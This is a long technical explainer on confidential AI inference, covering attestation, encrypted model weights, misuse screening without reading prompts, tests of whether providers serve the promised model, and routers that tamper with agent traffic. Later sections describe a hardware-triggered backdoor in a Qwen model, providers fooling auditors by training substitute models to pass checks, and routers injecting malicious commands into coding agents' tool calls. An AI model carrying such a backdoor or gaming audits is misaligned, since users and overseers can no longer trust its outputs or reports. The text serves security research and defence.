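With the production system, the agent opens a TLS connection and confirms that the server is using the key from the report. It then encrypts the prompt and sends it.

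This failure is easy to miss. Phala warns that its client library verifies the quote but doesn't check whether the operating system is a production or development version. Developers have to run a separate verifier for that. An agent that used only the library would send its prompt to a machine running either version.

### Who does the checking

Few users will compare hashes themselves. They rely on software or on another organisation, and must then trust whoever provides it.

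Client libraries differ widely in what they check. *venice-e2ee-proxy 0.1.1*, a client for the Venice AI service, deliberately leaves out lists of accepted measurements, so it doesn't establish which software is running. *shade-attestation 0.2.0* requires accepted measurements, a machine identifier from an approved list and no outstanding security advisories. A developer could describe either as "verifying attestation". Users must also trust the library's author and whoever maintains its list of hashes. If the library downloads that list from the operator without any other check, the operator decides which measurements are accepted.

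An app can run the check without involving the user. On Apple's devices, a background program checks the company's servers before sending anything. Apple writes both the server software and the program that checks it. It has published source code for the checking program, but users still depend on Apple to install the published version.

**Verification services** separate the operator from the verifier. NEAR AI (2026) acknowledged in August that in most deployments the company running the machines also checks the evidence. NEAR AI now sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, which returns a signed token. TDX users already have to trust Intel's processors, so relying on Intel for verification requires less new trust than relying on an unrelated company. NEAR AI describes the token as evidence of a genuine TDX machine in the expected state, so somebody else still has to review NEAR AI's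 own code.

A client that uses Intel's service also depends on NVIDIA's. Intel normally forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and issues no token if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. Intel also offers a local verifier for GPUs, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation information.

The client must also verify the token's signature, since anyone can write an unsigned token with favourable results. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests providers automatically every day, disclosed that code it inherited from Phala's verifier reads Intel's and NVIDIA's tokens without checking their signatures.

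Outside auditors can examine things that a client can't. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes Ernst & Young's examination of how Apple prepared its Private Cloud Compute servers from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone who relies on an audit has to trust the auditor and assume that nothing important has changed since. Automated checks are more current but cover less. The registry's daily tests don't cover reproducible builds or who controls upgrades, so the registry relies on manual reviews for those.

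### Apple's design and dstack

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. A device asks for a group of servers and checks that each one's measurements appear in the public log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it.

Apple also tries to limit the damage if a server is compromised despite a valid attestation. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the device sends a one-time credential that doesn't identify the user. The system that chooses the servers therefore can't easily route a particular person's requests to the compromised one. Standard attestation doesn't protect against this kind of targeting, because it covers only the machine.

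Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says researchers can download the server software and run it, with small changes, on a Mac. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. It has released source code for only some components, so researchers must study the rest as compiled programs.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that components capable of leaking user data need attestations rooted in at least two independent vendors, so forging one vendor's attestation shouldn't be enough. Apple also records the hardware in an append-only ledger. Apple thinks outsiders should be able to inspect the host's software, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source host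 system for this purpose.

Dstack is open-source software that different companies can use to run their own services. *Dstack* (2025) describes how smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain, can control which software versions run. A contract stores the hashes of approved versions, and a key management service supplies keys to the approved software. The key service also runs in a TEE, and the client must verify it separately, because a malicious one could leak the keys of every application it serves.

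| | Private Cloud Compute | dstack |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | All server programs in compiled form, source code for some | Source code of the operating system; application code if its developer publishes it |
| Where approved hashes appear | Apple's append-only log | Smart contract, if the service uses one |
| Who approves new versions | Apple | Whoever controls the contract |
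| Who checks before sending | Software on the user's device | Whatever client the developer chooses |

A system can pass every item on Phala's checklist and still be compromised, although Phala claims that "no compromise is possible" in that case. Phala argues that an attacker would have to change some component, which would alter a measurement. But an attacker can exploit a bug in the approved code without changing its measurement, and one who can forge attestations doesn't need the approved code at all. The contract's owners might also approve a malicious version, though the checklist does tell users to examine who owns the contract and how it can change.

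Apple's design better protects people who won't check anything themselves, because their devices refuse unlisted software by default. A developer willing to rebuild the software and run a full verifier can learn more from dstack, which lets them inspect the path from source code to measurement.

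## What has to change before a model can move inside?

Anyone can put an open-weight model on a protected machine, but if the weights are closed, their owner has to agree first and will usually want protection from the machine's operator too.

### Open and closed weights

Moving an open model into a trusted execution environment is mostly an engineering job. A developer can rent a confidential VM with a protected GPU, download the weights and start an ordinary model server.

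The client takes more work because it has to check the attestation and encrypt each prompt with the right key. In May 2025, Biderman and colleagues found no off-the-shelf code that covered the whole path from a laptop to a protected GPU, so they wrote their own protocol. Google Cloud supplies two software kits for this job, one for the client and one for the server in the TEE.

The owner of a closed model may agree to run it inside a TEE because customers want privacy, or to protect the weights from theft. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if only software inside a TEE can decrypt the weights, a thief has to break the same protections that guard users' prompts.

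The research institute RAND defines five security levels for model weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends TEEs for the top two levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed thieves, and requires those TEEs to resist physical attacks. NVIDIA says its design for closed models doesn't cover physical attacks, so that design can't reach those levels by itself.

### Releasing the key to the weights

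Suppose a developer licenses a closed model to a hospital, which will run it in its own server room. The developer wants to stop the hospital's administrators from copying the weights. Attestation-gated key release does this in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key service.
2. The hospital stores the encrypted file on its ordinary disks.
3. The hospital starts the approved server software in a confidential VM. The software creates a temporary key pair and requests an attestation that includes the public key.
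4. The key service checks the attestation's signatures and compares its measurements with the developer's policy.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the decryption key with the VM's public key and sends it. Only that VM can open the message.
6. The VM decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes packing the model's weights into an encrypted, signed container image. Companies already ship software in container images, so they can do this with their usual tools.

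The policy has to cover how the program starts as well as which program it is, because a startup argument might turn on request logging or open an administrator's interface. In Confidential AI's version, the right program with different startup arguments gets the encrypted weights but not the key to decrypt them.

Kubernetes made this harder to build. The company assumes that Kubernetes' central controller may falsely report which program is which, so the key service can't rely on it. The container that fetches the key also starts before the model server that will use it, so the system has to decide before the server is running whether to release the key.

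### Who controls the policy?

In NVIDIA's design, the model's owner decides which measurements to accept, and a key-release authority enforces that decision. The customer writes a separate policy on who may send data, where answers go and what the system may log.

Anyone who can edit the owner's policy can get the weights without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at a cloud company. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy to allow their own access, and decrypts the file. They compare three places for the key service:

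| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Easy to set up; may support attestation already | The cloud company, or a thief with the owner's account, can get around the policy |
| A machine the owner controls | The cloud company can't change the policy | The owner has to build it securely and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

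Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that using the owner's machine eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That overstates the protection, since an attacker could still break into that machine or trick an employee who has access to it.

Old software versions create another risk. Suppose the policy accepts versions 12 and 13 of the server, and researchers find a serious bug in version 12. The hospital upgrades, but the developer forgets to remove version 12 from the policy. An attacker with access to the hospital's machines can start version 12 again, get the key with a valid attestation, and use the bug to copy the weights.

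Removing a version from the policy stops future key releases, but a VM that is already running keeps its key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend logging every key release. For the riskiest models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

This policy protects the owner but not users, because the owner could approve software that records every prompt. Users need to check the same measurements themselves, which is why Red Hat calls for "mutual" attestation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post published with the white paper, says the company is exploring key servers run by independent parties. Those parties could then refuse a key to software they hadn't approved.

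### What operators have to give up

Engineers who run an ordinary model service can log in to a failing server, read the request that crashed it and try a fix. In a protected service, each of these steps would expose prompts or change the attested software.

Administrator access has to be removed first. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that the company's protected service has no debugging or support route into the TEE, so engineers have to reproduce faults on another machine with test prompts. Cohere adds that, because it stores nothing, it would have no readable prompts to give a court. That protects past prompts, but Cohere also writes the next version of its software, so protection against a future order depends on someone noticing if that version exposes prompts.

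Developers have to keep prompts and answers out of the logs. Cohere's operators can still see the model's name, response times, how busy the machines are, and the timing and size of network traffic, but not prompts or answers. The TEE doesn't enforce this by itself, because an application inside it can still write prompts to a log, as NVIDIA warns. Developers also have to check error messages and crash reports, which often include the input that caused the failure.

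Confidential mode also disables tools engineers use to speed up GPU code. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's Nsight profiler turned off its GPU tracing, which could otherwise leak protected memory. The mode restricts precise GPU timers too, because timings can reveal data. The standard timing function sometimes returned negative durations. Some serving software times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest, so its choice is no longer reliable.

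Asad and Grunseid used a different GPU clock and measured overall speed instead. They had to switch on the GPU's debug mode to get detailed traces, and a careful client would reject a GPU in that mode. Engineers therefore need separate machines for detailed tracing. Some code also has to change, because confidential mode blocks an NVSwitch feature that sends the same data to several GPUs at once.

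A company can no longer patch a running server without breaking the link between the attestation and the code. For an urgent security fix, it has to build a new image, publish its measurements, restart the machines and withdraw approval from the old version. If clients wait for outsiders to review the fix, they lose service or stay on the vulnerable version in the meantime.

**Adding machines** when traffic rises is harder too. Each new machine has to pass attestation before it receives any keys, weights load slowly in confidential mode, and suitable GPUs are scarce. The client must also encrypt its prompt without knowing which machine will answer. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes how each VM creates its own key pair and shares it only with VMs that have passed attestation, so any of them can decrypt the request. However, a single compromised VM could also decrypt traffic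 meant for the others. Cohere replaces the keys periodically, which limits how much one theft exposes.

Services often save the KV cache of a long prompt so that later requests with the same opening can skip part of prefill. This still works inside one VM. To move the cache to disk or to another machine, the service has to encrypt it with a key that only attested machines hold. Even with encryption, sharing a cache between customers is risky, because an unusually fast answer could reveal that someone else had sent the same text. Cohere gives each customer dedicated machines, which avoids this risk but leaves capacity idle when that customer sends few requests.

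### Screening for misuse without reading prompts

Providers look for people who use their models for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Many store prompts for this purpose and let staff read suspicious ones, which a private service can't do. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by OpenAI's Tetali, argues that safety doesn't require broad access to user data and that encryption and attestation can support safety checks.

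Checking one request at a time is the easier part. A classifier, a model trained to recognise misuse, can run in the same TEE and block a request before the main model answers, without anyone having to read the prompt. Anthropic has suggested that its protected software might run the model only with a classifier's signature, so an attacker who controlled the rest of the serving system couldn't simply skip the check.

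Some misuse shows up only across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of prompts that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. A service that deletes everything after each answer can't connect them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the company's 30-day retention rule and adds that stolen customer accounts are hard to spot without watching traffic over time.

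OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026 as a way to analyze requests together without letting its staff read them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the prompts and answers stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems examine related interactions for misuse and for agents that have gone wrong, such as one that keeps working after the user tells it to stop.

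If the system finds a problem, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, and decides whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal or explain. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because US law requires it to report such material. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

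The automated system still has to read unencrypted text somewhere. In the August announcement, OpenAI promises that staff can't access the content, but it doesn't mention a TEE or attestation for the screening. Without those, customers would be relying on OpenAI's policy and internal controls. OpenAI has since published a white paper on the system, which Miller links to, and now offers the screening alongside its protected inference service.

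Even an attested screening system would let some information out. For example, an alert with eight categories and four levels of severity has 32 possible values, so it can carry five bits. That is too little to reveal a whole document, but enough to answer a question about one. Someone who could change the classifier might make it raise a certain alert whenever a prompt mentioned a particular person. The attestation therefore has to cover the classifier's weights and settings as well as the program that runs it. But if the provider publishes the classifier so that users can inspect it, attackers can test prompts against it until they find some that pass. As a compromise, the provider could keep the classifier private, let outside auditors examine it, and publish only its hash, though users would then have to trust the auditors.

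False alarms are also harder to resolve. OpenAI can't read the flagged prompts, so it has to judge from the category and severity unless the customer volunteers more information. Both guilty customers and innocent ones with confidential data may refuse to do so.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September, send alerts to the customer instead. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity, which customers can store in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. The customer's staff investigate the alerts, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to find people to investigate the alerts.

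That suits a bank looking for a stolen password or a rogue employee. It is less useful if the customer is the attacker, since the customer receives the alert. Anthropic's announcement doesn't discuss that case or describe a TEE. Customers would control the stored logs but would still have to trust Anthropic with prompts while the model was running.

### Secret code and public checks

Someone has to examine the code behind a measurement, but model developers often want to keep their serving code private, because it can reveal a model's architecture and the techniques that make it fast.

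Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose making the protected program a general-purpose loader that contains none of the owner's secrets. The loader receives the architecture and weights in encrypted form, so its code can be open to everyone involved. The two companies also warn against letting one party control the build, and recommend a reproducible build that the other parties can check.

NVIDIA says the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules instead of giving each other unrestricted access to their source code. It recommends source review or an outside audit mainly for high-assurance uses. But it acknowledges that its design doesn't protect customers from a malicious program supplied by the model's owner.

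How much public code matters depends on who controls the network. The hospital in the earlier example can block the server's outgoing connections, which leaves secret code few ways to send prompts back to the developer. Someone using the developer's own cloud service can't block them, so public code matters much more for that user.

Anthropic's 2025 post describes a more detailed version of the loader. Most of the inference server would stay outside the protected area, where engineers could change it often. The small loader would decrypt the data and run only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code. This would make updates easier, but a user couldn't tell from the loader's measurement alone which signed program had processed a prompt. The user would have to trust Anthropic's internal review unless the loader also reported which program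 it ran.

The design also had two larger gaps. A separate server would decrypt each prompt to turn it into tokens, and Anthropic's post did not cover how that server would be protected. Anthropic also planned to rely on cloud companies to secure the hypervisor and the building, because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing. As described, the design protected the weights from theft better than it protected prompts from Anthropic.

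### Who has moved models so far

NEAR AI and Phala already run open models in TEEs for paying users, and outsiders can read much of their code. However, Miller knows of only one professional audit of these systems, the security firm zkSecurity's 2025 review of the dstack software that both companies use. Volunteers have since found several problems, and attackers exploited weaknesses at both companies in late 2026.

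Cohere launched its protected service for its own models on 16 September 2026, as an option in its Model Vault product. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that it cost no more than the standard version and returned an attestation report with every answer. Cohere describes the container images as open source in its documentation, but Kerner reported at launch that the company still planned to release the full serving software.

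OpenAI is at an earlier stage. It introduced its plan for Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September and began testing it with a few business customers in November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reported that the company was adding protected computing capacity but had set no date for general release. OpenAI describes the controls as verifiable, but how useful that is to customers will depend on which measurements and code OpenAI lets them examine.

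Anthropic called its 2025 design "just a sketch" and said it was too early to predict what products might follow. Its Claude models nevertheless appear in a catalogue of private services. Phala's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists the model with an Intel TDX attestation and Phala as the provider, but doesn't specify where Claude runs. Phala attests its own gateway, so the attestation most likely refers to the gateway, which passes prompts to Claude through Anthropic's ordinary API. In that case a buyer would get arrangement B, and Anthropic would still receive the prompt in readable form.

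## Does attestation prove that the promised model gave the answer?

Attestation identifies the software on a machine, but a language model consists mostly of its weights, which are data. A provider can run exactly the server program it published and still load a cheaper model's weights. Attestation can prove which model answered only if it also covers the weights and settings, and if the client can verify that the answer came from the attested machine.

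A provider can save a lot of hardware by secretly switching to a more compressed copy of the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at the usual 16 bits each, takes up 140 GB. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, so an 8-bit copy needs 70 GB and a 4-bit copy 35 GB.

### Audits of real services

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared nine companies' Llama services with the weights Meta published. The test collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service and from Meta's weights, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers match less often between the two sources than within each one, the service isn't behaving like the published model. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider) failed. Some were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model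 would be. The test can't identify the cause, which might be quantization, a watermark or a badly implemented setting.

Later audits looked at resellers, which sell access to closed models through their own accounts. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at three of the services with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, LLMmap identified a different model from the one on sale. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

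That count probably overstates the cheating. In four of the 11 cases, LLMmap named a newer or larger model than the advertised one, and a provider would be unlikely to make such a swap to save money. LLMmap's error rate is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false-alarm rate on servers they set up themselves, but *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap raised false alarms on 5 of 16 honest endpoints.

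A reseller's API can also perform much worse than the official one even when a fingerprinting test matches the promised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The resellers may have run the right model with different settings, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

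Fang and colleagues built a more reliable test from obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. When asked about such facts, a model often gives the same answer every time, even if it is wrong, and other models rarely give that answer. In a trial, the test caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints from real resellers. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two price levels, and the test flagged five of the cheaper versions but only one of the more expensive ones.

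In the most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper ones often get wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price failed for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. At the worst reseller, the model sold as Opus 5 got 41% of answers right, while the official API got all of them right.

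Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, and 7 of 35 reseller-model pairs had switched from pass to fail or the reverse. A single audit therefore gives little assurance about next month's answers.

### How a provider can pass a test and still cheat

A provider is harder to catch if it substitutes another model on only some requests. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a reseller sent a quarter of Astra's traffic to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their test flagged it only 4% of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same weakness in Gao and colleagues' test, which did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many requests an auditor needs to detect partial substitution.

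A provider might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. *KBF* generates new questions that look like ordinary requests, which makes them harder but not impossible to recognise. The provider can even train the cheaper model to pass the tests. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a training method that got substitute models past four auditing tools.

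Mild quantization is hard to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 8-bit copies of four models from the originals, but the classifiers' accuracy stayed close to 50%, the same as guessing. Benchmarks didn't help much either. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% and the original 78.2%.

### From the weights to a signed answer

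A TEE can replace these statistical tests with a chain of checks. Cai and colleagues built one for an endpoint serving Llama 3 8B:

1. The CPU's attestation covers the operating system's kernel, its startup settings and a small startup program.
2. The startup program checks the disk that holds the server software.
3. The server software hashes the weights and compares the result with the expected value.
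4. The server software creates a key pair, which lets clients confirm that they have reached this machine.

Anyone can download an open model and calculate the expected hash. With a closed model, clients can confirm only that the name always refers to the same hash. This check doesn't show that the hash belongs to the model the developer advertised, though Cai and colleagues consider it sufficient. An outside evaluator could link the hash to the advertised model by publishing the hash of the copy it tested.

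The right weights can still produce the wrong service. A server can load a 16-bit file and convert it to 4 bits in memory, compress the KV cache, or add a hidden system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's text. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, list all of these among the changes providers make to cut costs or serve commercial goals. The attestation therefore has to cover the startup configuration too. Settings that vary between requests, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, belong in a signed record of each answer:

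record = Sign(hash of request ‖ hash of weights ‖ settings ‖ hash of answer ‖ nonce)

The server signs this record with a key that never leaves the TEE. Wang and Tian use a similar record in their protected router. Theirs covers the request and the complete response, and includes a marker that the response ended normally, so nobody can cut the response short unnoticed. The record arrives only at the end, so a coding agent that runs a tool call while the answer is still arriving acts on text it hasn't fully checked.

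If the client's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, the client already knows that the attested software sent the answer. The signature matters when the answer passes through other machines, or when the client wants to prove to someone else what it received.

Each missing link gives a dishonest provider a different way to cheat:

| Missing link | What the provider can do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Run the published program with an 8-billion-weight model and sell it as the 70-billion one |
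| Measurement of the server program | Use a program that reports the expected hash whatever it loads |
| Startup configuration | Load the right weights, then convert them to 4 bits |
| System prompt and sampling settings | Add a hidden instruction to keep answers short, or limit the model's reasoning |
| Key created in the TEE | Show a genuine machine's attestation and answer from another machine |
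| Request covered by the signature | Return a signed answer to someone else's question |

A reviewer also has to check that the measured program can't pass requests to another server. Otherwise the attested machine could hold the right weights and never use them.

For machines whose attestation doesn't cover the application, Schambach and colleagues added a kernel module that hashes the running application and signs the result. The module receives its signing key only after the VM and GPU pass attestation.

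### What a complete chain leaves open

Even if every check succeeds, the client knows only that certain software ran certain weights on its prompt. The answer can still contain false claims or code that doesn't work.

The attested software may also contain a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's inference service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

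A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model's weights and that appears only under certain conditions. A backdoored model still passes a hash check, because the check only confirms that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed.

A backdoor's trigger can even be the hardware the model runs on. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reported in November on a demonstration by the security company CertiK. Two machines loaded identical weights for a Qwen model and received the prompt "hello Mr Andersen". The model replied with a greeting on a cloud server with an NVIDIA A100, but on a MacBook it made a tool call that opened the Calculator app.

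The two machines treat extremely small numbers differently. When CertiK doubled 2⁻¹³⁰, the server returned 2⁻¹²⁹ and the Mac returned zero. CertiK trained the model so that this difference switched part of the network on or off. Someone could test the weights on one kind of machine, find nothing wrong and publish the hash, and users on another kind of machine would still get the harmful behaviour.

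Attestation helps a little here because it identifies the GPU and the software, so testers can use the same combination. They could still miss a backdoor that responds to a secret phrase. This approach also assumes that nobody has forged the attestation.

### Checking the computation without a TEE

An alternative is to run the same prompt on the same open model and compare the answers, but they rarely match exactly. GPUs round numbers differently depending on the order of their calculations, and that order changes with the server's load. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a 235-billion-weight Qwen model, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

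*TOPLOC* tolerates these differences by checking the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. The provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. It can process all the tokens at once, as in prefill, which is much faster than generating them. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision without false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that its fixed thresholds miss smaller changes such as quantization.

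A more basic gap in activation fingerprints is that they don't prove the model generated the text. A provider could write any text, run the real model over it and send the resulting fingerprint, which would match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore calls such fingerprints proofs of "reconstructability" rather than of authentic generation.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by fixing the randomness. Many model servers pick each token by adding random noise to the model's preferences:

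score of a token = model's preference + temperature × noise

The server adds random noise to each token's score and chooses the token with the highest result. If the provider and verifier start from the same random seed, they get the same noise and should almost always choose the same token. Suppose the verifier scores "return" at 8.41 and "raise" at 8.40 with the noise included, but the provider chose "raise". Rounding could explain that difference, but it would be an unlikely explanation if "raise" had scored 5.2.

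In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, without adding overhead for the provider. A version that compares activations needed only two tokens but has the same gap as *TOPLOC*. Anyone can already use the seed method on an open model without the provider's cooperation by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise.

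The verifier needs the weights and a GPU that can run them, which rules out most users of closed models. *TensorCommitments* (2026) avoids rerunning the whole model. The provider commits to its activations during inference, which adds 0.97% overhead to one pass through the model, and checking adds 0.12%.

With **zero-knowledge proofs**, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, then produces a mathematical proof that this model turns the prompt into the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware.

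Proving takes a lot of computation, though the amount has fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight and token for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, or about 15 to 24 milliseconds a token. Running a model takes about two operations per weight and token, so a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 0.005 picoseconds per weight and token to process the same text. By that estimate, proving takes roughly 100 to 150 times as much GPU time. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights, but it cites another 2026 system, FlashProve, that does and needs 0.56 picoseconds for each weight the model uses.

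These proofs are more practical than older accounts suggest. Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, but they counted a separate proof for every token. *Sable*'s comparison divides the time for one proof among all the tokens it covers, which gives zkLLM a time of about 0.4 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take about 13 minutes.

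Providers can reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) split one run of Llama 2 70B into 163 pieces and committed to the values passing between them. They proved five pieces, which took 21 minutes on a machine with 2 TB of memory. Two of the five were always the first and last pieces, and the system picked the other three at random from the remaining 161. If one of those 161 were false, the audit would catch it with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. Reaching 95% would take 160 separate audits. The proof also covers a simplified integer version of the model, which can behave differently from the original. In Lim and Yong's test of TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the two versions ranked the same next token highest only about 85% of the time.

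*IMMACULATE* (2026) samples requests instead. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, receives an answer and immediately demands a proof for it. The provider has to store about 1 KB per token until the audit deadline passes. It can't know in advance which requests will need a proof, so it risks getting caught whenever it cheats. This also addresses the problem of providers that serve the real model only to auditors. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem by making the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features before it learns what the auditor will check.

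### Choosing a method

| Method | What the user has to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output test | Auditors get the same service as other users | $0.003 to $0.67 per audit |
| Replay with a shared seed | The verifier is honest and has the right weights | Nothing for the provider; one fast pass through the model for the verifier |
| Activation fingerprint | As for replay, and that the provider didn't write the text itself | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus the same pass |
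| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography is sound and the commitment is to the right model | About 15 to 24 ms of proving per token for 32 billion weights, without hiding them |
| TEE | The chip makers and attested code are sound, and nobody has forged the attestation | 3% to 15% less throughput in Cai and colleagues' test |

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cheapest output test in the table. The test prompts a model 250 times to pick from short lists of numbers, letters or colours, then compares the options it picks most often with those the official API picks most often. For some models, even a small change in settings made the test reject the right model.

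The TEE figures come from an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, and the smaller loss occurred at 64 simultaneous requests. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35% or more on an H200, so the loss depends heavily on the set-up.

A TEE is the best choice when a user wants assurance about every answer from a closed model, because replay would require the weights and proofs still take too much computation for routine use. It is also the only method in the table that keeps the prompt private from the provider while the model runs. A hospital that already needs that privacy can also verify the model with little extra overhead, provided the attestation covers the weights and settings.

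If the provider won't offer attestation, the user can only test outputs, or replay them if the weights are public. A buyer comparing resellers can reject the worst of them for less than a dollar each. Replay is also better than a TEE for a company that uses an open model, doesn't mind the provider reading its prompts and can check a sample of answers afterwards, because the company can run the replay on its own GPUs. Zero-knowledge proofs suit the occasional high-value answer that two parties need to agree on without trusting the same chip maker.

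Users of an attested service still have reason to test its outputs occasionally. Attestation would not have revealed Anthropic's sampling bug, but comparing the outputs with those of a correct copy of the model could have.

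## Can it remove trust in routers that pass requests on?

A model server in a TEE can sign its answers, but many clients reach models through a router that can read and rewrite whatever it forwards. TEEs offer two ways to prevent this. The client can encrypt its prompt so that only the machine running the model can read it, or the router's code can run in a TEE.

### How often routers tamper with requests

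Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online shops such as Taobao and 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed summary of the study, the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from harmful commands. The agent executed every tool call that came back, while monitoring software checked for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also sent traceable secrets through the routers, including Amazon cloud credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

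An injection counted only if the router changed a tool call to run a command or install a package that an attacker controlled. A credential counted as abused only if someone later used it.

| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected a malicious command or package | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

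These counts are minimums, because this test can't detect a router that copies credentials without using them. Some routers also hide their attacks, so a short trial would miss them. One began injecting commands only after 50 requests. Another attacked only agents that ran commands without asking for approval, and only on projects written in Rust or Go.

The absence of credential theft among the 28 paid routers isn't strong evidence that they are safer than the free ones. If both kinds stole credentials at the same rate, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases of theft about 30% of the time. The sample also comes mostly from Chinese-language shops and forums and leaves out enterprise services, so it can't be used to estimate how often large services such as OpenRouter tamper with requests.

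A user may not know which routers handle a request. A reseller can buy access from a second reseller, which buys it from OpenRouter, and all three can read the prompt. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and strangers soon added them to such chains. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, Codex was running commands without asking for approval.

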